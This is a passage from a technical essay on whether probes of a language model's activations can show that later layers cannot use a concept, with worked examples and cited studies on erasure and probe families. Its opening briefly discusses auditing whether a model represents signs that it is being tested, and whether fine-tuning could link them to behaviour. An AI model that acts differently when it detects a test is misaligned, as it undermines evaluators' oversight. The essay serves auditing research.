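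For the lender's model, this may be the best test available. An auditor can submit the same application twice, change only the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. The method requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the property being tested and that cover the cases of interest. Elazar and colleagues preferred to alter activations partly because it is difficult to change a single property of a text. For example, nobody can change a word's part of speech without changing something else in the sentence. Signs that a model is being tested are similarly hard to isolate, because an auditor may not know which features of the input the model treats as signs of a test.

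### What fine-tuning could unlock

Those who favour matched probes can reply that even a perfect test of this kind applies only to the model's current weights. A model's behaviour may be unaffected by signs that it is being tested, even though the model still represents those signs in a form its later layers could read. A short round of fine-tuning might then be enough to connect them to its behaviour, and the original audit would not have revealed this risk. A credible null result from a matched probe would rule this out, unless the earlier layers changed too.

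Activation oracles offer some evidence that the concern is realistic, because training increased how much information the copies could extract from activations. The untrained copies recovered about 5% of the facts about the fictional people. Training raised this to about 14%, although none of the training examples came from a model that had learned those facts. On the held-out classification tasks, training took the copies from near chance to well above it. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is imperfect, because the copies received the activations near the bottom of the network and had almost all their layers retrained, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model leaves the activations in their usual place.

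If future weights count, as the matched-probe side replies, the auditor also has to specify which weights a developer might change, because retraining only the last layer allows far fewer computations than retraining all the layers above the probed activations.

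## Which later computations a probe would have to match

An auditor who wants a probe to match a model's later layers has to decide how much of the model to copy. Pimentel and colleagues copied a single component, an attention head. In a transformer, the auditor could choose a component from any later layer, because they all read from the residual stream. A block ten layers later receives the probed vector plus whatever the blocks in between have added. The auditor could instead copy the whole stack of layers between the probed activations and the next token. Even that may be too little, because each token a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next one.

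A null result is easiest to obtain, and to trust, for a single component. But even if copies of all the components fail when tested one by one, the model may still be able to use the concept, because components in sequence can extract a concept that none of them could extract alone.

### Why a null result doesn't carry forward

Mutual information obeys a rule called the data-processing inequality. For any function $t$ of the activations,

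$$I(t(R);Y) \leq I(R;Y)$$

If V-information obeyed the same rule, one null result would cover everything after it. Whatever the later layers did to the activations, a probe from the same family would still find nothing. But the cipher example from Xu and colleagues breaks the rule. If $R$ is the enciphered text, $t$ is decryption and $\mathcal{V}$ is a class of functions for processing ordinary language, then

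$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(R) \to Y) > I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) \approx 0$$

The rule does hold when applying $t$ and then any function in $\mathcal{V}$ is equivalent to applying a single function in $\mathcal{V}$. Every predictor on $t(R)$ then has a counterpart in $\mathcal{V}$ that makes the same predictions from $R$, so $t$ can't raise the V-information. Linear probes meet this condition when $t$ is linear but not when it includes a ReLU, which is why a linear probe could fail on the BlueDot puzzle layer and succeed one layer later. MLP probes of a fixed size don't meet it either, because putting another layer in front of an MLP makes a deeper one that the family may not contain.

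Computation can also make something harder to read. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on "rule 30", which repeatedly updates each cell in a row based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the row after eight updates, but not when working backwards from the later row to the earlier one. A failed probe at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the layers before it as well as those after it.

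### Four clusters and a softmax

Even at the last layer, where only a linear map and a softmax remain, a linear probe can be too weak. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that with more than two classes, the softmax's nonlinearity is enough to recover a concept that linear probes miss.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and the texts form four equally large clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The concept is whether the two signs differ, which is called exclusive or (XOR). Neither coordinate correlates with the concept, so a linear probe's convex loss is lowest when its weights are zero. The probe then predicts 50% for every text, so the linear V-information is zero.

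Now take a linear layer with four classes, followed by a softmax, with the weight vectors

$$\theta_1 = \alpha(1,1), \quad \theta_2 = \alpha(-1,1), \quad \theta_3 = \alpha(-1,-1), \quad \theta_4 = \alpha(1,-1)$$

A text at (1, 1) gets the logits $2\alpha$, 0, $-2\alpha$ and 0, so the probability of class 1 is

$$\frac{e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha} + 2 + e^{-2\alpha}}$$

This is 78% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99.5% for $\alpha = 3$. The other clusters work the same way, so the chosen class identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. Classes 2 and 4 mean that the signs differ. A second linear classifier can predict the concept perfectly from the chosen class alone.

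A language model wouldn't need the second classifier if its vocabulary had synonyms. If classes 2 and 4 were "yes" and "yeah", and classes 1 and 3 were "no" and "nope", a final layer with these weights would answer "do the signs differ?" correctly almost every time. This qualifies the case for linear probes at the last layer, because a linear probe's failure shows only that no single logit, and no difference between two logits, is a useful linear score for the concept. The choice among many tokens could still express it.

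### When a linear null result does protect

Ravfogel and colleagues call activations guarded against a concept $Z$ if their V-information about $Z$ is below some small $\varepsilon$. Earlier researchers had assumed that if a linear classifier was trained for another task on guarded activations, its answers couldn't reveal the concept.

They proved that this is true if the classifier has only two possible answers. Their theorem uses a family $\mathcal{V}^{\delta}$ of thresholded linear classifiers, which give an answer the probability $\delta$ on one side of a cut and $1-\delta$ on the other. If $\hat{Y}$ is the answer of any two-way linear classifier, then

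$$I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(R \to Z) < \varepsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(\hat{Y} \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

The proof works because applying one thresholded linear classifier to the output of another gives a classifier of the same kind. If the second classifier receives only a yes or a no, it can keep the answer, flip it or ignore it, and in each case the result is still a thresholded linear classifier of the original activations. If it receives one of four possible answers, it can also group the first with the third and the second with the fourth, which no single threshold can do.

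The paper's second theorem applies when a set of cuts divides the activations into regions, each containing only texts with the same value of the concept. In that case, even if the activations are guarded against ordinary linear probes, there is a softmax classifier with enough classes whose answers reveal as close to the full 1 bit about an evenly split concept as one likes.

The two-way theorem also requires more than a failed linear probe. When half the texts have the concept, the V-information for the thresholded family is $(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\log_2\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the best linear cut and $\delta$ is above one half. The four clusters don't meet the theorem's condition, because a cut that separates one corner from the other three is 75% accurate. Even a two-way classifier can leak in this case, because its answer to "is the text in the top right corner?"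 carries 0.31 bits about the concept. An auditor relying on the theorem therefore needs a null result for the accuracy of the best cut as well as for cross-entropy.

If no linear cut in any direction beat 50% accuracy on a concept present in half the examples, the activations would have the same distribution with and without the concept, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, and so would not encode it at all. But accuracy close to 50% doesn't rule out that the concept is encoded. If the concept is whether an even number of 100 independent signs are negative, the best cut is right only about 54% of the time, although the signs determine the answer exactly.

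Ravfogel and colleagues tested the leak on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They took BERT's final-layer vector for each biography and applied a projection trained to stop a linear probe from finding gender. Afterwards, linear classifiers were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained two linear classifiers in sequence, with the first choosing one of several labels and the second predicting gender from that label alone. The pair recovered almost all the information about gender with 4 to 8 labels, but only some of it with 2.

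The researchers trained the first classifier in this test to help the second, so its labels had nothing to do with professions. When they trained two-way classifiers to tell professions apart, the answers revealed much less about gender. So gender remained usable after the erasure, but the experiment gives little reason to think an ordinary profession classifier would use it.

### Components in sequence

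An auditor can make a similar mistake by training a copy of each later component on the probed activations and counting the failures. It is better to train each copy on the activations that the original component receives, because this catches concepts that the trained layers first convert into a more readable form, as happened with the country feature. Within a single pass through the model, a success at a later layer also proves that the full set of activations at the earlier layer encoded the concept, because mutual information can't rise from one layer to the next.

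But this procedure tests only the model's current weights. After fine-tuning, the intermediate layers might start preparing the concept for the layers above them. The procedure can also miss a concept that the trained model uses only in combination with another. For example, if a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each is true half the time, its answer is uncorrelated with either condition alone. To claim that the whole stack couldn't use a concept under any weights, an auditor needs a probe that can represent every function the stack can.

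Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that one extra layer can greatly reduce the size a decoder needs for a task. Their task is a chain of lookups in which each answer is needed for the next, such as finding a person's office, then that office's manager, then that manager's birthplace. For a chain of $L$ lookups in an input of $n$ tokens, the size of a decoder with $L$ layers must grow as a power of $n$, while with $L + 1$ layers it only needs to grow as a power of $\log n$.

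The theorem describes how a model's size must grow with input length. It rules out a decoder with $L$ layers and $n$ input tokens if the number of heads, times their dimension, times the bits of precision, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. For two layers and a million tokens, this limit is about 1.06, which every real model exceeds, so the theorem doesn't show that any real model is too small. It does show that an auditor can't assume in general that a copy of some layers is nearly as good as a copy of them all.

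### Tokens the model writes and reads again

Chen and colleagues also showed that a single layer of the smaller size can solve the chain of lookups if it is allowed to write $L$ intermediate tokens, a process called chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the decoder computes a token, appends it to the input, and runs again on the longer input. A probe that copies one pass through the later layers can't represent everything a model can do by running them hundreds of times.

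Nor is there a natural number of tokens at which to stop. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that more steps make strictly more problems solvable. For any reasonable function $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of yes/no problems that transformers can solve with about $r(n)$ written tokens on inputs of length $n$. The theorem assumes an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows with the length of the text, and it ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show that doubling the number of tokens helps. Still, an auditor who says that a model can't use a concept "even by thinking aloud" should state how many tokens that allows.

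With enough tokens, the family becomes almost too large to be useful. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such a model can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm. If ciphertexts were always encrypted with the same key, some setting of the model's weights would include that key, and the auditor would have to call the ciphertexts usable. The unlimited probe had nearly the same problem, since it also counted ciphertexts as readable.

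Information can also bypass the probed layer during generation. At each new position, the attention heads read the prompt's activations at every layer, including layers below the probed one. Suppose the auditor has shown that the layers above layer 20 can't extract a concept from the prompt's activations at layer 20. This result covers the first token of the answer. The second token also depends on layer 20 at the first token's position, and the heads in layers 1 to 20 may have brought the concept there from the prompt's activations at lower layers. To cover a whole answer, the auditor would have to test layer 20 at every position the model writes.

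### What the later layers can see

A probe may also fail because it receives too little of the later layers' input. Let $A$ and $B$ be two independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. One token position stores $A$ XOR $B$, which is 1 if the tosses differ, and the next position stores $B$.

| $A$ | $B$ | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
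| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

$A$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value the first position holds. The mutual information between $A$ and the first position is therefore zero, so even the strongest possible probe on that position alone can't predict $A$ better than chance, however much data it is trained on. The same is true of the second position, although the two positions together determine $A$.

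A single attention head can combine them. Write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that XOR becomes multiplication. The first position then stores $x = ab$ and the second stores $b$, and their product is $xb = a$. Attention scores are products of this kind. If the head forms the query $b$ at the second position and the key $5x$ at the first, its score for the first position is $5a$. With a score of 0 for its own position, the head gives the first position the weight

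$$\frac{e^{5a}}{e^{5a} + 1}$$

which is 0.993 if $a = 1$ and 0.007 if $a = -1$. If the head also copies a constant marker that only the first position has, its output equals this weight and reveals $A$.

This arrangement can arise in ordinary text. Suppose someone answers a yes/no question twice, either answer is equally likely each time, and the concept is whether the two answers differ. Before the first attention layer, each position holds only its own word, which alone gives no information about whether the answers differ. In a decoder, the first position doesn't receive the second answer at any layer.

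*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports an example with Greek sentences. Before the words that set the structure of a relative clause had appeared, decoding of the sentence type was at chance at every layer. After the clause, it was above chance from the early layers onward. The paper describes this result as expected, because the earlier text doesn't determine the sentence type. Probing only the earlier position would have given a null result at every layer, and a more expressive probe wouldn't have helped.

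A probe therefore has to match what the later layers receive as well as what they can compute. One attention head receives activations from every position it can attend to, and the stack that produces the next token receives the probed layer's activations at every position in the prompt. *InfoFlow* (2026), a framework for analysing transformers, gives each position at each layer a set of the input positions whose information is still accessible there. The set starts with the position itself, and attention adds the sets of the positions it reads from. An auditor could use these sets to find which positions a probe has left out.

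### Conditional probing

Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed, can reveal information that appears only in combination. The researcher picks a baseline $C$ and trains two probes. One receives the baseline together with the activations $R$, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores in bits estimates the conditional V-information:

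$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C, R)$$

Hewitt and colleagues used a word's own embedding as the baseline, to measure only the information that the activations add to the word itself. On coarse part-of-speech labels, ELMo's second contextual layer scored 0.04 bits below the first when they subtracted the baseline's score, and 0.02 bits below when they conditioned on the baseline.

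In the coin example, $R$ would be the first position and $C$ the second. A probe given only the second position has a loss of 1 bit, while a sufficiently expressive probe given both has a loss close to zero. The first position therefore contributes nearly 1 bit about $A$ given the second, though it contributes nothing alone. This is consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' proof that the conditional information must be zero if $R$ is independent of $Y$ and $C$ *jointly*. That condition isn't met here, because the first position is independent of $A$ and of $B$ separately but not of the pair.

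The remedy is only partial, because the probe family must still be able to combine the two inputs. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes in their experiments. A linear probe given both positions in the coin example would receive the same four clusters as before, so its V-information would again be zero.

The auditor must also choose the right baseline. If a concept is split across ten positions and can be recovered only from all ten together, conditioning on only eight of the other nine leaves the result at zero. The auditor would not have to guess the baseline if the probe received every position available to the later layers.

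Even with a good baseline, a small gain is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, as in a meta-analysis. To weight the studies properly, the model must infer how much their true effects differ. Garg probed for a quantity that depends on those weights, with the studies' reported sampling variances as the baseline. On new data dominated by sampling noise, the gain in $R^2$ from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the gain available from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations supplied about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop is not evidence that the model's representation got worse. Similarly, a conditional gain of zero is informative about the activations only if the full input could have added something to the baseline.

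### Turning a component's output into an answer

A copied component outputs a vector, not a label, so the auditor has to add a readout, which becomes part of the probe. $\mathcal{V}$ is then the set of functions that the component and readout can compute together, which may be larger or smaller than the auditor intended.

A linear readout usually changes little because an MLP block already ends in a linear map, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 r + b_1) + b_2$. If the readout multiplies the block's output by a vector $w$, then $w^\top W_2$ is a row of weights that the block's own output layer could have had. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the same kind of readout in transformers that classify text, where a linear map turns the final vector at one position into a number and a sigmoid turns that number into a probability.

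A nonlinear readout can enlarge the family considerably. If the auditor puts a small MLP on top of a copied attention head, the probe may succeed at a task that the head can do only with the help of the next MLP block. Choosing among discrete labels can have the same effect. The four-class layer in the quadrant example is linear up to its softmax, but picking a class and then grouping the classes lets it compute XOR.

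A readout can also shrink the family of functions a probe can compute. The logit lens is the extreme case because its family has only one function. The model's frozen token scores are much less restrictive when they follow a copied layer with trainable weights, because training can adjust that layer to represent the concept along the direction the scores use. Pimentel and colleagues' trained probe could likewise adapt to their tree readout, while BERT's frozen heads could not.

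For a null result, a readout that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak, because if the larger family of probes fails, the smaller family within it fails too. If the copy succeeds, the auditor can retrain it with a linear readout to see whether the component can extract the concept without the stronger readout.

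## MLP, kernel and low-rank probes as stand-ins for later layers

Auditors usually train a standard probe, such as a small MLP, rather than an exact copy of the model's later layers, and hope that it can compute whatever those layers could. The probe family must be "expressive enough relative to" the model, as *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, puts it. Otherwise, one can't conclude from a probe's failure to find a concept that the later layers can't find it either. For each common probe family, one can work out what the activations must look like for every probe in it to fail, then check whether a later layer could still extract the concept from them.

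### Linear probes compare averages

A linear probe, $q(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wr + b)$, has the same form as the model's output layer. It also resembles the first step of every attention head and MLP block, which is a linear projection of the residual stream. *LEACE* proves that all linear probes fail exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid Y = y] = \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{for every } y$$

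The result holds for cross-entropy and for any other loss that is convex in the probe's output.

Both directions of the proof are short. Suppose first that the averages are equal. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss on the texts with a given label is at least its loss on their average vector. That vector is the same for every label, so the probe does no better than a constant. Now suppose that the averages differ, and start from the best constant prediction, with $W = 0$. The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the row $W_y$ is

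$$P(Y = y)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid Y = y]\big)$$

For some $y$ this is not zero, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

An auditor can therefore check a linear null without training a probe, by comparing the class averages. But such a null shows only that the class averages are equal, and the classes may still differ in other ways. In the simplified country feature, texts with a country and texts without one both average zero and differ only in how far they lie from that average.

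The theorem doesn't extend to AUC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUC when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose a third of the texts with a concept have $r = 2$ and the rest have $r = -1$, while all the texts without it have $r = 0$. Both groups average zero, but the score $-r$ ranks a text with the concept above a text without it two times out of three, so its AUC is 0.67. The paper also notes that the averages come from a sample, so activations guarded on the data used to fit an eraser may not be guarded on new data.

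*LEACE* defends linear methods for deep networks on the grounds that networks often encode features in linear subspaces, so nonlinear erasure may be unnecessary. This is a sensible reason to choose a linear eraser, but it isn't enough for an auditor to claim that a concept is absent, because the network may encode that particular concept nonlinearly.

### Probes that compare more than averages

The proof doesn't depend on where the vector $r$ came from. It applies equally if the auditor first transforms the activations with a fixed function $\phi$ and trains a linear probe on $\phi(r)$. All such probes fail exactly when

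$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(R) \mid Y = y] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(R)] \quad \text{for every } y$$

Let $\phi(r)$ list all the coordinates of $r$ and all products of two coordinates. The probe's score is then a polynomial of degree 2, $r^\top A r + w^\top r + c$. Attention scores are also sums of products, so this family resembles the part of a head that compares tokens. A degree-2 null means the classes have the same mean and covariance. This would rule out an encoding like the country feature, where the average of $r^2$ is 1 for country texts and 9 for the others.

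A degree-2 probe's failure wouldn't rule out an encoding in which texts with and without the concept differ only in moments above the second. Suppose that a one-dimensional representation $r$ is −1 or 1 with equal odds for texts with the concept. Of the texts without it, half have $r = 0$, a quarter have $r = -\sqrt{2}$ and a quarter have $r = \sqrt{2}$. Both groups have mean 0 and mean square 1, so the best degree-2 probe is no better than a constant. The average of $r^4$ is 1 for the first group and 2 for the second, so a degree-4 probe would detect the concept, and so would a small MLP.

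A kernel probe can use an infinite list of features without writing them down. A kernel $\kappa(r, r')$ measures how similar two vectors are, and it equals the dot product $\phi(r)^\top\phi(r')$ for some list of features $\phi$. The probe's score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples $r_1, \dots, r_N$:

$$f(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n\, \kappa(r_n, r) + b$$

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

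$$\kappa(r, r') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|r - r'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A class's mean embedding is the average of $\phi(R)$ within that class. A kernel null means that the mean embeddings are equal, so texts with and without the concept are, on average, equally similar to any given point. For the Gaussian kernel, equal mean embeddings imply equal distributions, so an exact null would show that the concept is not encoded at all.

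If a language model keeps every prompt distinct, its activations retain information about any concept that the prompt determines and that varies from prompt to prompt. When a Gaussian kernel probe scores at chance on such a concept, the cause must be limited data or a poor choice of the kernel width $\sigma$. With a tiny $\sigma$, each training example resembles only itself, so the probe learns nothing that applies to new texts, while a huge $\sigma$ makes the probe behave almost like a very low-degree polynomial.

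### One hidden unit is enough for an exact null

An MLP probe with one hidden layer also trains a linear readout on transformed activations, but it learns the transformation:

$$q(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 r + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. The obvious comparison is with the MLP block in a transformer. For an exact null, it doesn't matter if the probe has fewer hidden units than the block.

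If no probe with a single ReLU unit beats a constant, then the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top r + b)$ is the same for texts with and without the concept, for every $w$ and $b$. For a fixed $w$, the averages across all $b$ determine how the activations are distributed along the direction $w$. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the activations then have the same distribution with and without the concept, so the concept is not encoded.

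If V-information were exactly zero for even the smallest MLP probe, it would also be zero for any later layer, but this will almost never be true in a language model. The useful claim is that V-information is small, for instance below 0.05 bits, and unlike an exact zero, such a bound depends on the probe's width. For linear and low-degree polynomial probes, V-information can be exactly zero even when a later layer can easily decode the concept.

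### An MLP probe beside an MLP block

GPT-2 Small has activation vectors of 768 numbers, and each of its MLP blocks has 3,072 hidden units. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 4,096 and 14,336. Researchers often use probes with far fewer hidden units.

A narrow probe can greatly understate what a block could extract. Suppose texts are spread evenly along one direction in 100 equal bands, and every second band holds the texts with the concept. Along this direction, the output of a probe with $m$ ReLU units consists of at most $m + 1$ straight pieces, and each piece can switch between "no" and "yes" only once. A probe with 8 units can therefore switch at most 9 times, which limits its accuracy to 55%. On a test set of 300 texts, an auditor could easily mistake this for guessing. A probe with 99 units can classify every text correctly, and so could a block with thousands of units, although the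 block might need an impractical number of examples to learn the pattern.

A probe wider than the block has the opposite problem, because it can succeed by computing something the block could not. If it fails, the block would fail too, as long as both use the same activation function and training came close to the best probe.

The activation functions often don't agree. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the difference is slight. Llama models use a gated block, which multiplies two projections of its input $n$:

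$$W_o\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g n) \odot W_u n\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication of the two vectors. Because $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-x) = x$, two hidden units are enough to compute the product $(g^\top n)(u^\top n)$ exactly for any two directions $g$ and $u$. A ReLU probe can only approximate a product, and it needs more units for a closer approximation. The family of ReLU probes with as many units as the block may therefore still leave out some of the block's functions.

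Normalisation is easier to overlook. Transformer blocks don't receive the residual stream as it is. Llama models first divide the vector by its root mean square:

$$n(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k r_k^2}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned vector of scaling factors and $d$ is the length of $r$. GPT-2 also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Two texts with activations $r$ and $2r$ look the same to the next block, so it can't use a concept encoded only in the length of the vector. A probe on the raw activations could read the concept and wrongly suggest that the block can too.

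The reverse happens when the concept depends on how large one component is relative to the whole vector. Dividing by the vector's length turns this into a simple threshold on that component, but a small probe on raw activations has to learn the division. Applying the model's normalisation before the probe fixes this and takes almost no extra compute. The probe then can't distinguish $r$ from $2r$, which is right for imitating a single block but too strict for a stack. Each block adds its output back to the unnormalised stream, so $r$ and $2r$ lead to sums that point in different directions, and later blocks could detect the difference.

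### Concepts that both probes missed

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a case in which both linear and MLP probes failed. It covers 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using passages that are mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. Agarwal reduced each passage's token activations to a single vector, using 19 methods such as taking the last token or averaging over all tokens. Linear probes on these vectors did well on some concepts, with an average AUC of 0.96 for passages about planning, but badly on five others: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and the density of negations.

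Agarwal trained a two-layer MLP probe on the averaged activations to check for nonlinear encodings. On the five hard concepts, the MLP scored 0.008 to 0.18 below the linear probe. Agarwal concluded that both probes were near chance, that the MLP was overfitting, and that the models' representations limited the scores. A reference method that selected important tokens by their gradients also stayed near chance.

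The result is weak evidence that the concepts are absent. Agarwal reports the average AUC for four of the five concepts, and the averages are between 0.39 and 0.41. These are below chance, and reversing the sign of the score would give the same probes an AUC of about 0.6. Scores this far below 0.5 suggest that the probes learned something from the training data that was systematically wrong on the test data. A plausible cause is that, for these concepts, Agarwal made the negative examples by copying the positive passages and removing or replacing the telltale words. If one version of a passage is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a probe that has learned to recognise the passage will give the test version the training version's label, which is wrong. An MLP memorises more easily, so it would make this mistake more often and score even lower, as it did here.

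The probes also received much less information than the model's later layers do, because their inputs were averaged over tokens. A word such as "because" or "however" is one token among several hundred, so averaging nearly erases its contribution. An attention head can give most of its weight to that one token, and it matches averaging only if it attends to every token equally.

Agarwal's account of two concepts is also inconsistent. Legal formality and negation density are listed both among the concepts for which the MLP clearly beat the linear probe on Llama and Gemma and among those for which it did worse. All of this supports only the conclusion that small probes trained on pooled vectors did not learn to separate these particular pairs of passages.

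### Gender hidden from one kernel

Kernel probes let researchers try many kinds of nonlinearity. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested whether hiding a concept from one kernel would hide it from others. They used GloVe vectors, which give each word a single fixed representation, for words labelled male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, every kernel predicted the label with over 99% accuracy.

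Their method trains a classifier to predict gender from the kernel's features $\phi(r)$. At the same time, an adversary chooses one direction to remove from those features so that the classifier does as badly as possible. Because most probes need ordinary vectors, the researchers then trained an MLP to produce new word vectors whose kernel features match the edited ones. The table gives the average accuracy of fresh classifiers trained on these new vectors. Guessing would score about 50%.

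| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 98% | 93% | 89% | 97% |

In the polynomial row, a polynomial kernel with the same settings as the one used for erasure recovered gender only 59% of the time, while one with different settings recovered it 98% of the time. An auditor who tried only the first could wrongly conclude that gender had been mostly erased. Combining several kernels for the erasure did not prevent this any better. An MLP with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time in every case. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that exhaustively erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept remains an open problem.

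A nonlinear probe can be weaker than a linear one. The sigmoid kernel scored 49% after every kind of erasure, while linear classifiers reached up to 65%. An auditor who ran a linear probe and then a sigmoid kernel as a nonlinear check would have seen both fail and missed that the concept was almost fully recoverable.

These numbers are consistent with the theorem that equal Gaussian mean embeddings leave nothing to recover, because the erasure never made the embeddings equal. It removed one direction out of a potentially infinite number, used an approximation with 1,024 features, and relied on a trained network to get back to ordinary vectors. The Gaussian classifier's 69% confirms that some information remained even for the kernel that the erasure targeted. The experiment therefore covers the case auditors usually face, where a probe's score is low but not zero.

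### Why no standard kernel equals a transformer layer

The closest match between a kernel and a transformer component comes from research on syntax. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the structural probe's distance between the projected word vectors $B r_i$ and $B r_j$ with one derived from a kernel. This makes the probe nonlinear without adding any parameters to train. On vectors from multilingual BERT, the Gaussian kernel attached more words correctly than the linear probe in all six languages tested, with gains from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. A polynomial kernel did worse than the linear probe in four of the languages, and a sigmoid kernel did worse in all six. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and again found the Gaussian kernel more effective than the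 linear probe on BERT.

White and colleagues suggested that the Gaussian kernel does well because it resembles attention. If the projected vectors $B r_i$ and $B r_j$ both have length 1, then

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\|B r_i - B r_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = e^{-1/\sigma^2} \exp\left(\frac{(B r_i)^\top (B r_j)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is the exponential of a dot product, which is what a head computes before it normalises its weights. The resemblance assumes that all projected vectors have the same length and that keys and queries share one matrix $B$, and neither is true of real heads. The second assumption matters more, because a kernel gives the same value in both directions, a weakness it shares with the symmetric probes that recovered 5 bits less syntax from BERT. White and colleagues also discuss a simpler possible explanation for the Gaussian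 kernel's advantage. Its distance can never grow large, so training concentrates on nearby words, which are the ones that attachment accuracy depends on. On a second measure, which compares all the distances in a sentence, the Gaussian kernel was best in only two of the six languages.

Matching a layer with a kernel also faces more general obstacles. The softmax in an attention head makes the weight on one token depend on the scores of all the others, while a kernel compares two vectors without regard to the rest of the text. An MLP block learns its features during training, while a standard kernel fixes them in advance. The sum of two functions from a kernel family is always in the family, but the sum of two functions that an MLP block with $m$ units can compute may need $2m$ units. A kernel family can approximate everything a block computes, but only if it also includes many functions the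 block cannot compute.

### Low rank is not the same as linear

An attention head's score for two tokens can be rewritten with a single matrix:

$$(K r_i)^\top (Q r_j) = r_i^\top M r_j, \qquad M = K^\top Q$$

This is a bilinear form, so it is linear in each token's vector when the other is held fixed. In BERT, $K$ and $Q$ project 768 numbers down to 64, so $M$ is a 768-by-768 matrix with rank at most 64. A bilinear probe with a rank cap of 64 therefore matches the score of one BERT head. It doesn't match a whole attention layer, which has 12 heads, each with its own projections. Many newer models also rotate the keys and queries by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens, and a matched probe would need the same rotation.

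Rank and linearity are separate properties. A probe's rank is the number of directions it reads from the activations, and its linearity depends on how it combines those readings. A linear probe for a yes/no concept has rank one, while a linear probe that distinguishes 45 parts of speech can read up to 44 directions. The product $(u^\top r)(v^\top r)$ reads only two directions but is nonlinear. If a linear probe fails, an auditor can add directions, allow nonlinear combinations, or do both. For a yes/no concept, adding directions doesn't help if the probe stays linear, because it sums its readings into one score, which is equivalent to reading a single direction.

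It is easy to misjudge which concepts a rank cap will miss. If a concept shifts a thousand neurons by a tiny amount each, it is spread over many dimensions, but a probe can add up the shifts along a single direction. A cap does harm when each direction has to be processed separately before the results are combined. Suppose that 100 coordinates vary independently around zero in normal distributions, and that the concept raises the variance of each from 1 to 1.2. The means are equal, so linear probes fail completely. The best nonlinear probe squares its readings and adds them up:

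| Directions read | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.82 |

Choosing directions carefully doesn't help the lower-rank probes, because all directions are equally informative. A model with a wide MLP block could read this concept fairly well, while a rank-1 probe would give what looks like a null result. Capping the rank shrinks the signal but doesn't remove it, because whenever two classes have different covariances, their variances differ along at least one direction, and the square of the projection onto that direction carries some information. So if every rank-1 quadratic probe performs exactly at chance, every quadratic probe does too. But a measured AUC of 0.53 for a rank-1 probe is little evidence of what a higher-rank probe would reach.

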